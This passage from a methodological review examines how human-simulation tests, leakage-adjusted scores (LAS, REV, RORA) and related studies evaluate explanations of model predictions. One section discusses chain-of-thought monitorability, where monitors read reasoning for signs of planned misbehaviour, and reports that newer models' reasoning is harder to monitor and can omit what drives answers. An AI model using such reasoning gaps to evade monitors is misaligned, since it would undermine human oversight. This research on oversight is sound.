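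They picked 100 film reviews at random from those that LimitedInk had classified correctly, and extracted five rationales from each, covering 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of the text. As a control, they selected random text from the same reviews. Each random selection had as many words as the rationale it was compared with, and as many separate pieces as LimitedInk's rationales had on average. If the number of pieces had differed, LimitedInk might have done better or worse than the control only because its text was less or more broken up. They replaced the hidden words with rows of dots of random length, so that judges couldn't work out how long the review was.

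Each review therefore existed in ten versions. Shen and colleagues divided 200 qualified workers into ten groups and the reviews into batches of five. In each batch, the first group saw LimitedInk's rationales at 10% for the first review, 20% for the second, and so on up to 50% for the fifth. The second group started at 20% and ended with the fifth review at 10%. Five groups rotated through the lengths this way with LimitedInk's rationales, and the other five did so with the random text. Every review was shown in all ten versions, but no worker saw more than one version of the same review.

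Because the groups were small and each task was open to only one of them, Shen and colleagues had to leave the tasks up for six days, and workers still completed only 1,169 of the 1,400 planned assignments. Each assignment covered five reviews, for a total of about 5,800 judgments, or roughly 585 for each combination of method and length.

With 10% of the text, judges were right 61% of the time with LimitedInk's rationales and 63% of the time with random words. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference (*p* = 0.02), but they tested the average label that judges chose (1 for "positive", 2 for "negative"), not how often judges were right. The reported standard deviation of 0.71 is also too large for a list of ones and twos, so the average must include other numbers, probably for judges who marked the text as an empty input. Comparing the accuracies directly, with about 585 judgments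 each, gives a *p*-value of about 0.5, even if we treat all the judgments as independent. The shortest rationales were no better than random words, but there is no good evidence that they were worse.

At greater lengths, LimitedInk pulled ahead. The study's figures for positive and negative reviews show where the advantage came from.

| Text shown | Negative reviews recognised: LimitedInk (%) | Random (%) | Positive reviews recognised: LimitedInk (%) | Random (%) |
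|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 60 | 77 | 74 |
| 30% | 76 | 61 | 78 | 78 |
| 40% | 76 | 63 | 85 | 79 |
| 50% | 78 | 63 | 84 | 84 |

Nearly all of the rationales' advantage over random text came from negative reviews. With random text, judges recognised about six in ten negative reviews at every length, perhaps because a hostile review also contains plot summary and a few compliments. With rationales, they recognised more than three-quarters once the rationales covered 30% of the text. For positive reviews, random text did about as well as the rationales at most lengths. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, so researchers should report accuracy separately for each label.

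The average for the two kinds of review rose from 69% to 77%, then to just over 80% when readers saw 40% of the text, and hardly changed after that. Shen and colleagues suggest that 40% gives readers about as much information as they need, and note that most earlier studies of the same reviews had extracted only 10 to 30%. The 40% figure comes from one system and one set of long reviews, where it amounts to almost 300 words, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a tweet or a contract.

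### Why correct predictions aren't enough

Shen and colleagues describe their scores as accuracy in predicting the model's labels, although they asked judges to guess the sentiment of the full review. Both descriptions fit because LimitedInk had classified every review in the study correctly, so the model's answer was always the correct answer, as in Carter and colleagues' image test. We therefore cannot tell from the scores whether a judge recognized the evidence the model had used or worked out the reviewer's opinion from half a sentence about the acting.

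Including reviews that the model gets wrong would help. Suppose the model labels a negative review positive, and its rationale consists of a few compliments to the lead actor. With only two labels, every judge who gets the review wrong has matched the model, so one percentage measures both how many judges matched the model and how many got the review wrong. If 80% of judges answer "positive", the rationale has conveyed the model's evidence to those judges but also misled them about the review.

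Jain and colleagues did not filter out the model's errors, but they scored judges against the correct answer, which doesn't show how often the judges reached the model's answer. FRESH's score on MultiRC was about 0.67, so suppose it was right on 67 of the 100 items. Judges who read its unbroken passages were right on 69. Depending on how many items both got right, the judges and the model could have given the same answer on as many as 98 items or as few as 36. The rationales would be excellent guides to the model's answers in the first case and misleading in the second, but the published accuracy fits both. Recording the model's answer next to each judge's answer would settle the question without any extra judging.

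### Enough for a reader

As with images, a high score shows that the selected evidence is enough for a human reader, but not that the model used it. In Jain and colleagues' study, accuracy was highest (99% and 87%) for rationales that people had marked, and these did not explain any model's answer.

Jain and colleagues call FRESH's rationales faithful by construction because the classifier receives no other text. Random words would be faithful in the same sense if they were the classifier's only input. The authors acknowledge that this guarantee doesn't explain why FRESH chose a particular snippet or how the classifier used it. They conclude that faithfulness and plausibility are "not mutually exclusive, but also not necessarily correlative".

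A judge and the model can even both reach the correct answer from bad evidence. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with a positive review that a model classifies correctly from a fifth of its words. The model relies on the phrase "life-affirming", but the rationale leaves out the "not" before it. A judge who sees only the phrase will also answer "positive" and be marked correct, and nobody will notice that the phrase doesn't express the reviewer's opinion.

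### Legibility and coverage

We can also ask whether the reasoning a language model writes before its answer contains what a reader needs to reach that answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned this question into two scores from 0 to 4. They designed the scores for monitoring, in which a person or a program reads a model's reasoning for signs of planned misbehaviour.

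Legibility is whether the person who asked the question can read and follow the reasoning without help. The text has to be in the language of the question, but the reasoning may be confused or follow wrong approaches. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning this person needs to reach the model's output without adding any non-trivial step. Emmons and colleagues illustrate the scores with a right triangle that has legs of 3 and 4 and therefore a hypotenuse of 5.

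| Reasoning before the answer "5" | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras' theorem and works through the sum | 4 | 4 |
| The same in German, after a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Only the arithmetic, starting from √(3² + 4²) | 4 | 3 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5." | 4 | 2 |
| A dream in which clouds are shaped like 3² + 4², 9 + 16 and 25 | 2 | 2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |
| The full derivation, then a retraction in favour of an invented law that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

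The last example shows how coverage differs from an uncovering test. A judge who followed the reasoning to its end would answer 2.92 instead of the model's 5 and score nothing. Coverage is still perfect, because the text contains the steps that lead to 5 and a monitor could find them. The rubric also gives full coverage to a model that says it is guessing at random on a multiple-choice question, although a reader can't reproduce a random guess. Both rules make sense for monitoring, where the aim is to see the reasoning, but they make coverage a weaker standard for explanations.

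The scores also come from a language model rather than from people trying to reach the answer. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main experiment, reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, and estimates what a person could do. Emmons and colleagues checked that its scores fell when they encoded the text, replaced words with nonsense or removed paragraphs. This shows that the grader detects damage, but not that people could follow the undamaged texts. They also point out that the grader's ability determines which steps count as trivial. A strong model may fail to flag a gap that would stop a human reader.

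The study graded five models from 2025 on difficult questions in mathematics, science and abstract puzzles. Legibility ranged from 97.3 to 99.9% of the maximum, and coverage from 95.3 to 99.4%. The study included only questions the models had answered correctly, so that confused reasoning would not lower the scores. As in the LimitedInk study, this leaves out the reasoning behind errors.

Researchers still use the two scores. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) applies the same prompts with GPT-5.6-Luna as the grader. It combines legibility $L$ and coverage $C$ as $\sqrt{LC}$, so the German text in the table would get zero. It also reports coverage against the length of the reasoning, since a longer text is more likely to include something relevant, just as a larger heat map shows judges more of a photograph.

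The near-perfect results of 2025 may not describe current models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that developers publish a legibility score. It cites OpenAI's disclosure that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as legible but "more challenging" to monitor than before, so text can evidently stay readable while becoming less useful for oversight. Emmons and colleagues also intended their scores for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and fewer tasks will qualify if models need less writing.

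Researchers could turn coverage into a true uncovering test by giving people the reasoning and asking them to finish the task. They would have to cut the text off before it states the answer, or people could copy it. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) run this kind of test on partial reasoning, but with weaker language models as the readers.

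Even if people passed such a test, it would show only that the text is sufficient for reaching the model's answer. Emmons and colleagues say that their scores don't measure faithfulness, which they think nobody can yet measure directly. Legibility and faithfulness can rise together. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training a model only for faithfulness raised its legibility, again scored by a language model, by 1.5 points on average. But research summarised in *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) found that models can leave out what drives their answers, and that an answer often stays the same when researchers cut the reasoning short. So a text may contain everything a reader needs to reach the answer even though the model didn't need that text.

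### Which steps influenced the next ones

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell how a model used its own reasoning. The study used 30 reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for 15 grade-school maths problems. The problems were easy enough that both models solved all of them and participants could concentrate on the reasoning.

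To find out which sentences mattered, Levy and colleagues removed one earlier sentence at a time, kept the others, and had the model write the next sentence again. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, the removed sentence had influenced the original. A language model judged how similar the two were, and the researchers used only clear cases. They made the models always choose the most probable next word, so that chance could not cause a difference.

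Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 questions each. They saw the problem and the reasoning up to a marked sentence, and had to pick the one earlier sentence, out of four, whose removal would change the marked one. As a hint, they also saw how the changed sentence would begin.

Participants were right 29% of the time on average, against 25% by chance. The best participant reached 48%. Neither a technical education nor frequent use of AI made a significant difference, and people who took longer over a question did no better. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%, which is not possible with 25 questions). Agreement among readers is therefore weak evidence that they have understood the model.

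In one question, a man buys 16 glasses, with a discount on every second one. After working out a price of $64, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this depended on the sentence that calculated the discounted price. The right option was the opening line, "Okay, let's see," though nothing in its meaning would lead a reader to expect that. Without that line, the model went straight to stating the total cost.

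Levy and colleagues conclude that models use language by very different rules from people, and that we should investigate reasoning texts instead of taking them at face value. The glasses example also has a less dramatic explanation. If the model was almost equally likely to double-check its work or to state the total, any small change to the text could have changed which one it did. Always choosing the most probable word removes random variation between runs, but not this sensitivity to small changes.

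The removal method also misses evidence that occurs more than once. In a problem about sheep in three cities, the marked sentence multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get Charleston's number. Most participants chose the sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, and the test counted this as wrong. But the model had repeated that fact just before the marked sentence, so removing the first mention made no difference. Participants also could never choose the sentence immediately before the marked one, which may often be the most obvious influence. It was left out of the options because a model usually writes it again when it is removed.

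Participants correctly answered 37.8% of the questions about DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% of those about Qwen-3, which is below chance. Levy and colleagues found this difference highly significant, but their analysis accounted for variation between participants, not between questions. With about 25 questions per model, a few unusual questions could explain much of the gap.

The study is good evidence that people cannot reliably predict how removing a sentence will change the next one. It is weaker evidence that they misunderstand how a model reaches its answer, because Levy and colleagues recorded changes to single sentences and not to the final answer. For example, "Wait, is that right?" may have had no effect on the model's answer for the price of the glasses. A closer test of faithfulness would use harder problems, find the sentences whose removal changes the model's answer, and ask readers to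 pick them out.

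## Explanations that give the answer away

An extracted rationale contains only words from the input, but a free-text explanation can also contain the model's answer. Judges who are supposed to work out the answer can then copy it. Researchers call this leakage. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, whose answer is "true".

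| Explanation | Text |
|---|---|
| Answer restated | "The answer is True." |
| Evidence | "Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses." |
| Both | The evidence, followed by "The answer is True." |

After reading the first explanation, a judge can name the model's answer but not why the model gave it. The second gives facts to check and leaves the judge to draw the conclusion. The third contains the same facts, but we can't tell whether they helped a judge reach the model's answer. Judges may score close to 100% with all three, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. An explanation can also leak the answer less openly, for example by combining the question and answer into one sentence, as in "Chuck Norris could ride a horse."

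### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a score, LAS, that accounts for leakage. It built on forward simulation, where judges can succeed regardless of the explanation's quality if they can guess the answer from the input or if the explanation states it.

To account for guessing, Hase and colleagues measure the gain from adding the explanation. Let $c_i(x,e)$ be 1 if the judge reaches the model's answer on item $i$ from the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise. Let $c_i(x)$ be the same for the input alone. The gain on the item is $c_i(x,e) - c_i(x)$, which can be 1, 0 or −1.

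To deal with leakage, they also test whether the judge reaches the model's answer from the explanation alone. If so, the item counts as leaking ($k_i = 1$), and otherwise as non-leaking ($k_i = 0$). They average the gains within each group and then take the mean of the two averages:

$$G_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i = k}\big[c_i(x,e) - c_i(x)\big], \qquad \mathrm{LAS} = \frac{G_0 + G_1}{2}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of items in the group. Both groups have equal weight, so a large number of leaking items cannot dominate the score.

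The following eight items are invented. "Yes" means that the judge reached the model's answer.

| Items | Explanation alone | Input alone | Input and explanation | Gain per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | No | Yes | +1 |
| 4, 5, 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 8 | No | Yes | No | −1 |

Judges reach the model's answer on five of the eight items without the explanation and on seven with it, a gain of 25 percentage points. The explanations raise the judges' score by 50 points on the six items where they leak the answer and lower it by 50 points on the two where they don't. LAS gives the two groups equal weight, so it is zero.

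The two scores can also rank explanations differently in practice. Hase and colleagues mostly used T5, a language model from 2019, in place of human judges. On common-sense questions, T5 predicted one system's answers 92.3% of the time when it saw that system's explanations. When it saw human-written explanations, it predicted the answers they supported 90.1% of the time. The human-written explanations scored higher on LAS, with 14.7 points compared with −1.3 for the system's.

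LAS can depend heavily on a few non-leaking items. In the invented example, a non-leaking item counts three times as much as a leaking one, and the imbalance can be much greater with real explanations. Estimates made with T5 suggest that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak the answer. A study of 200 e-SNLI items would then have about six non-leaking ones, and changing the gain on one of those by 1 would move LAS by about 8 points, more than the 4.3 that e-SNLI's human explanations scored. If every item leaks, LAS is undefined because there is no second group.

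Guessing also blurs the line between leaking and non-leaking explanations. If judges must choose between two answers, an uninformative explanation will count as leaking about half the time. The non-leaking group then contains only items on which judges did not choose the model's answer, either because the explanation alone pointed them to the other one or because they guessed wrong. A "cannot tell" option would separate misleading explanations from uninformative ones.

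A more basic problem is that LAS doesn't remove the benefit of copying, because within the leaking group it still compares a judge who has been given the answer with one who hasn't. Jiang and colleagues computed LAS for several kinds of explanation on ECQA's common-sense questions. Sentences such as "The answer is Rio de Janeiro" scored 0.506, while full human explanations scored 0.365.

### Leakage and human approval

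Judges tend to rate leaking explanations slightly higher. Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate from 1 to 5 how well explanations supported the answer, without telling them who or what had written each one. On the common-sense questions, explanations from which T5 could recover the answer averaged 2.58, and the others averaged 2.44. On e-SNLI, the averages were 3.21 and 3.02. Ratings had no clear relationship with whether an explanation improved T5's predictions. These results fit the popularity of GPT-3's explanation about applying for a job, which did little more than restate the answer.

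Hase and two co-authors also did the judge's task themselves on 600 items. For each item, one of them saw the input, another saw the explanation, and the third saw both, so nobody saw the same item twice. Their responses matched T5's result on whether the explanation leaked the answer for 468 items, or 78%. The match was weaker on whether an explanation helped. Explanations helped T5 on 159 items, but helped the researchers on only 50 of those. On most of the rest, the explanation made no difference to the researchers, often because they could already predict the answer from the input.

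### Crediting only what goes beyond the answer

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, wanted a score for new information. They first combine the question and the answer into a sentence that explains nothing. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One language model, $g'$, sees only this sentence $b$ and estimates the probability of the answer $y$. A second model, $g$, also sees the explanation $r$. The score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

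$$\mathrm{REV} = \log g(y \mid r, b) - \log g'(y \mid b)$$

For example, if the explanation raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, REV is 0.47. An explanation that only repeats the sentence should score about zero, and one that supports a different answer should score below zero.

The combined sentence given to $g'$ includes the answer, but $g'$ doesn't see the question or the options, so it still has to work out which part of the sentence is the answer. Jiang and colleagues found that an explanation consisting only of the question scored 0.436, higher than the average for good human explanations on either of the datasets they used. This is likely because a model with both the question and the combined sentence can find the answer by comparing them.

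Chen and colleagues checked REV against people's ratings of 230 ECQA questions, each with four explanations. Three workers judged whether each explanation justified its answer and, if so, how much information it added, from 0 (none) to 3 (enough). Explanations that didn't justify their answer scored −1. People and REV both ranked human-written explanations highest, followed by those from a model given the correct answer, a model that answered before explaining, and a model that explained before answering. LAS reversed the last two. REV also matched people's judgments 80% of the time on whether 250 of GPT-3's explanations supported their answers. But GPT-3 had written all of them to support a given answer, so labelling every explanation as supportive would probably have matched people's judgments often too.

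RORA takes a different approach, which is to find the leaking words and teach the scoring model to ignore them. It has three steps:

1. A very simple model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Jiang and colleagues assume that a simple model can't follow an argument and will rely on giveaway words, so they mark the words that most influence its predictions.
2. A second model rewrites the marked words to suit each possible answer. One copy of the horse explanation might end with "True" and another with "False", while the facts and the answer to be predicted stay the same.
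3. The scoring model trains on all the copies, with a penalty for relying on anything that predicts the answer in some copies but not in others.

The RORA score is the log probability that this model gives the answer, minus the log probability for a model that sees only the question. The table shows the average scores on StrategyQA, the true-or-false dataset that includes the Chuck Norris question. In the last column, the scoring model trained on the original explanations without any of the three steps.

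| Explanation | REV | RORA | RORA without the three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | −0.038 | 0.115 | 0.121 |
| Evidence and answer | 0.145 | 0.119 | 0.673 |
| Question and answer in one sentence | −0.005 | 0.043 | 0.505 |
| Answer only | 0.147 | 0.038 | 0.673 |

A perfect score, for going from a coin toss to certainty, would be 0.693. Without the safeguards, "The answer is True" came close to that. With them, adding the answer to the evidence barely changed the score, which is the correct result. REV failed this test because its combined sentence already reveals whether the answer is true or false. On ECQA, where answers are words or phrases, both REV and RORA scored the two explanations with evidence well above the two without.

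Jiang and colleagues compared RORA with human ratings on the same scale from −1 to 3. Three workers rated each explanation that GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Flan-T5, all models from 2023 or earlier, had written for 229 StrategyQA questions. RORA's correlation with the ratings of individual explanations was 0.36, clearly better than REV's 0.05, but it accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings. RORA also ranked the four models in the same order as people did, with GPT-4 first and Flan-T5 last. The version without the three steps produced the same ranking, so the ranking is not evidence that removing leakage brought the scores closer to human judgment.

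The ratings measure how much an explanation adds in support of a given answer, not its faithfulness. Jiang and colleagues had the models explain the dataset's answers rather than their own. When asked to explain why the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers to the White Sox, GPT-3.5 replied that it could give no rationale because the answer was wrong.

### Hiding the answer words

Researchers can't train human judges to ignore certain words, but they can black the words out. When Jiang and colleagues did this with their scoring models, the gaps became clues. English puts "not" after an auxiliary verb, so a gap in that position, together with the form of the main verb, suggests a negation. A human reader could make the same inference. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) add that synonyms can reveal an answer even when its name is hidden,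 and they recommend including a baseline explanation that just names the answer.

Masking can also remove too much. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, built a tool for inspecting explanations of answers to questions about images. One of its automatic scores, contrastiveness, measures whether an explanation supports the model's answer more than the other options. The software first masks every option in the explanation. A language model then estimates the probability $p_k$ that the remaining text supports each option $k$, and the score for the model's answer $m$ is its share of the total:

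$$\text{contrastiveness} = \frac{p_m}{\sum_k p_k}$$

In one example, a model said that a cow and a sheep had a symbiotic relationship, but its explanation also mentioned competition. The estimates were 0.915 for symbiosis and 0.995 for competition, so the score was $0.915/(0.915+0.995)$, or 0.479. This low score shows that the explanation supports competition at least as well as symbiosis.

In another example, the model's answer was that a shirt was white when it was black. The colour was both the answer and the main evidence in the explanation for choosing between the options. Masking the colour words left little to distinguish white from black, and the score was 0.001. A low score seems right, because the explanation was poor and contained claims that the image didn't support. But if the masked text were neutral, each option would get a roughly equal share. A score of 0.001 means that the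 language model rated another option much higher, apparently with little basis. In a user study, five of the 16 participants came across cases in which masking seemed to leave too little evidence.

Masking is safer when the answer is only a label, such as "true" or "option C", because the label isn't part of the evidence. When the answer is a colour, number or object, it would be better to remove only the sentence that states the conclusion and keep the answer word where it describes the evidence. Researchers can then ask a few people to check that the edited explanations still contain the reasons.

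### When an explanation should reveal its answer

Even a perfect method of removing leakage would sometimes damage good explanations, and a ban on leakage would reward vague explanations over conclusive ones. Hase and colleagues say that leakage does not make an explanation bad. In one of their items, the first sentence describes a girl and the second says that a boy runs into a wall. The explanation is "A girl is not a boy." Both T5 and the researcher could tell from the explanation alone that the model's answer was "contradiction", but it is also a good reason for that answer. Similarly, the steps of a valid proof entail its conclusion, so a competent reader can often supply a missing last line.

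The uncovering test shows the same conflict. It counts judges reaching the answer from an explanation alone as a success, while LAS counts this as evidence of leakage. The judges may have reasoned from evidence or copied the answer from the explanation. Copying is usually impossible with an extracted rationale because the input it comes from doesn't state the answer. With free-text explanations, researchers need to distinguish reasoning from copying.

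Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) go further in *FRAME* and propose that the model's answer, used as its own explanation, should receive the highest possible score. This is almost the reverse of what REV and RORA aim for, partly because they are meant to measure different things. *FRAME* measures whether an explanation is consistent with the answer, and no explanation can be more consistent with the answer than the answer itself. Such a test can detect an explanation that supports the wrong option, which is a serious fault, but it can't show that an explanation contains a reason. Chan and colleagues accept that consistency doesn't fully capture faithfulness or plausibility and treat it as a prerequisite for both.

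Penalizing leakage during training has had limited success. When Hase and colleagues did this with one of their systems, the share of leaking explanations on the common-sense questions fell from about 86% to 75%. LAS rose from −1.3 to 3.1, but the increase was not statistically significant.

### The controls a study needs

Researchers can measure how much of a result leakage accounts for instead of banning it. A study of free-text explanations needs four conditions in addition to the main one, in which judges see the input and the real explanation.

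| Condition | What judges see | What researchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The input | How often judges can guess the model's answer |
| Explanation only | The explanation and the answer options | How often the explanation is enough by itself |
| Answer restated | The input and a sentence stating the model's answer | How well judges do by copying |
| Explanation from another item | The input and an unrelated explanation | How much any fluent text influences judges |

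Suppose judges correctly predict the model's answer 60% of the time without an explanation and 95% of the time with one. If they also reach 95% when they see only "The answer is True" or its equivalent, the 35-point gain is no evidence that the explanation contains anything else. To find out how much gain remains when judges can't copy the stated answer, researchers can remove it from the real explanations and run the test again.

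If the borrowed explanation comes from an item with a different answer, it may mislead judges and so make the real explanation look better. A stricter control uses an explanation of similar length from a different question with the same answer. Chen and colleagues did something close to this when they scored 250 sentences that contained the right answer but came from a general knowledge base. These averaged 0.26 on REV, compared with 1.14 for the human explanations. On a question about how dogs communicate, "Bark is covering" scored −4.37. But "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43 as a reason for parking in a driveway, almost as much as the human explanation's 0.48. Human judges would presumably have noticed that this sentence was nonsense, so the control is worth running with people.

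As in the uncovering test, no judge should see the same item twice. A study with 100 items, five conditions and three judges per item in each condition needs 1,500 judgments. These would cost only $180 at the $0.12 that Wiegreffe and colleagues paid for each side-by-side comparison.

Some designs give judges less opportunity to copy the answer from the explanation. In *ConSim* (2025), judges see explanations only while learning how a model behaves, then predict its answers to new inputs without them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation, where judges already know the model's original answer, so an explanation that restates it doesn't help them.

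## Predicting the model's answer when the input is shown or changed

An uncovering test hides most of the input, because a judge who could see all of it might not need the explanation. In a simulation test, judges see the input and predict the model's answer, which they can't determine from the input alone. For example, they might see a photograph of a wolf or a husky and predict which of the two a particular model will choose. They succeed if they name the model's answer, even when it is wrong.

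### The gain over the baseline

To allow for guessing, researchers can score a simulation test by the same gain that Hase and colleagues used in LAS, $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}$. Here Acc is the share of items on which judges predict the model's answer, with or without explanations. A high baseline leaves little room for improvement, so *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also divides the gain by the most it could have been:

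$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

A rise from 60% to 70% counts as 0.25, and a rise from 90% to 95% counts as 0.5. The measure becomes unstable near 100%, because one more correct prediction in 100 counts as 0.5 when the baseline is 98%.

If the test contains few of the model's errors, judges can score well without learning anything about the model. Suppose the model is right on a share $a$ of the items, and a judge knows the correct answer with probability $q$. If there are two possible answers and the judge ignores the model and answers the question directly, the chance of matching the model is

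$$P(\text{match}) = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal) used a network that classified film reviews correctly 81% of the time. On a random sample of reviews, a judge who reads the reviewer's opinion correctly 95% of the time would match the network in about 78% of cases. If the network is wrong on half of the items, a judge would match it 50% of the time however accurately they read the reviews, and could do better only by learning how this network behaves. This calculation assumes that people find the items the network gets wrong no harder than the rest. If the same items are hard for both, judges will score above 50% just by making the same mistakes as the network.

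Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of the network's right and wrong answers for each label, so judges saw far more errors than ordinary users would. The overall score therefore doesn't show how well people would predict the network in everyday use. Researchers can report separate scores for right and wrong answers, so that readers can weight them by how often each occurs.

### Five kinds of explanation, two kinds of test

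According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier study had isolated the effect of explanations. In several studies, judges predicted the model's answer to an item while reading the explanation for that item, even though some explanations include the answer or its probability.

They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One task used sentences from film reviews, and the other used personal records from which a second network predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test used one kind of explanation:

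- LIME imitates the network's behaviour near one input with a weighted sum, and shows the five words or attributes in the sum with their weights.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the same answer very likely.
- Prototype is a network that classifies an input by its similarity to typical examples, and shows the closest one.
- Decision boundary shows a series of small edits that ends in a different answer.
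- Composite combines all four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the network's answers, then predicted the network's answers to 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the answers to the same new inputs again. They never saw an explanation of an input they had to predict, so the explanations could not reveal the network's answer.

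In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, its correct label and the network's answer, then predicted the network's answer to an edited version of the input. They then repeated the predictions with an explanation of the original answer. The edit changed the network's answer half the time, so assuming it would stay the same was no better than guessing.

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose or fell once students had explanations. The dataset columns combine both tests, and the test columns combine both datasets.

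| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy (%) | 62.7 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data and Prototype's gain in the counterfactual test are statistically significant. With twenty comparisons and a 5% threshold, chance would produce about one such result, so the evidence for these two gains is weak. The evidence that explanations did not help in the other comparisons is no stronger, because most of the margins of error are between 8 and 12 points. The study's 2,166 predictions were spread over ten combinations of method and dataset, so it could detect only large effects.

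Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had given its answer. On the income data, Composite had the second-highest average rating, 5.1, behind LIME, but it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. For film reviews in the counterfactual test, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of anywhere from −2.9 to +5.2 points. As in the study by Buçinca and colleagues, people's opinions of the explanations did not reliably predict which ones would help them.

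In one item, the explanations did not show judges that an edit would change the network's answer. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's rule for this answer was the word "bittersweet". The edited review began with "A teary film", so the rule no longer applied and did not indicate that the answer would turn negative. LIME listed five words, including the three that the edit would change, but gave them such small weights that nobody would have expected a different answer. Across all types of explanation, judges got only 7 of 13 predictions right for this item.

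### Picking the model's answer out of four

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, showed judges a photograph and four explanations, such as heat maps, each for a different possible answer. Judges had to pick the explanation for the correct answer and, for two of the methods, the explanation for the model's answer. They didn't see the names of the answers, so they couldn't simply choose the answer they believed was right.

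Besides Grad-CAM, the studies covered three networks with built-in explanations. BagNet adds up the evidence for each answer from small patches of the image. ProtoPNet compares parts of the image with typical patches from its training photographs, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree. Fifty workers on Mechanical Turk took part in each study. The table gives their accuracy on photographs of birds, where random guessing would score 25%.

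| Judges had to find | The model was | Grad-CAM (%) | BagNet (%) | ProtoPNet (%) | ProtoTree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Right | 71.2 | 45.6 | 54.5 | 33.8 |
| The correct answer | Wrong | 26.4 | 32.0 | – | – |
| The model's answer | Right | 69.2 | 50.4 | – | – |
| The model's answer | Wrong | 53.6 | 30.0 | – | – |

When the model was wrong, judges with Grad-CAM found the correct answer about as often as they would have by guessing, but they found the model's answer more than half the time. Scoring only correct answers would not have shown this.

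BagNet always chooses the answer with the most total evidence, so judges only had to find the map with the strongest colours. They succeeded 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, apparently because the four maps looked so similar. With either method, judges looking at everyday ImageNet photographs found the model's answer 43 to 48% of the time when the model was right and 33 to 36% when it was wrong.

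Kim and colleagues compared these scores with 25% instead of running a group without explanations, since judges with neither names nor maps would have nothing to choose between. That is reasonable, but scores above 25% could still come from superficial cues. If the map for the model's answer is usually the most compact, judges can pick it without understanding the evidence. Testing judges on four maps from an untrained network would show how often they can pick the answer from such cues alone.

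In a separate task, judges saw the explanation for a single answer and said whether they thought the answer was right. They believed 54% to 67% of the wrong answers about birds. Judges find it harder to persuade themselves to accept an explanation when they see four side by side.

Kim and colleagues also checked three automated scores that measure how well a heat map covers the object in the picture. The scores had almost no correlation with judges' confidence in an answer and no meaningful relationship with their choices among the four maps. A map can cover a bird accurately without showing which species the model chose.

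### Learning from explained examples

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), judges saw explanations only while learning about a model. They studied five images with the model's answers and heat maps, then predicted its answers to seven new images without maps. They did this three times, studying 15 examples in total. They could look back at the examples during the test, unlike Hase and Bansal's students, some of whom had trouble remembering what they had learned.

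The score compares judges who studied $K$ examples with explanations to judges who studied the same examples without them:

$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{P(\text{predicting the model's answer after training with explanations})}{P(\text{predicting it after training without explanations})}$$

A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. Colin and colleagues combined the results of the three sessions into one number for each method.

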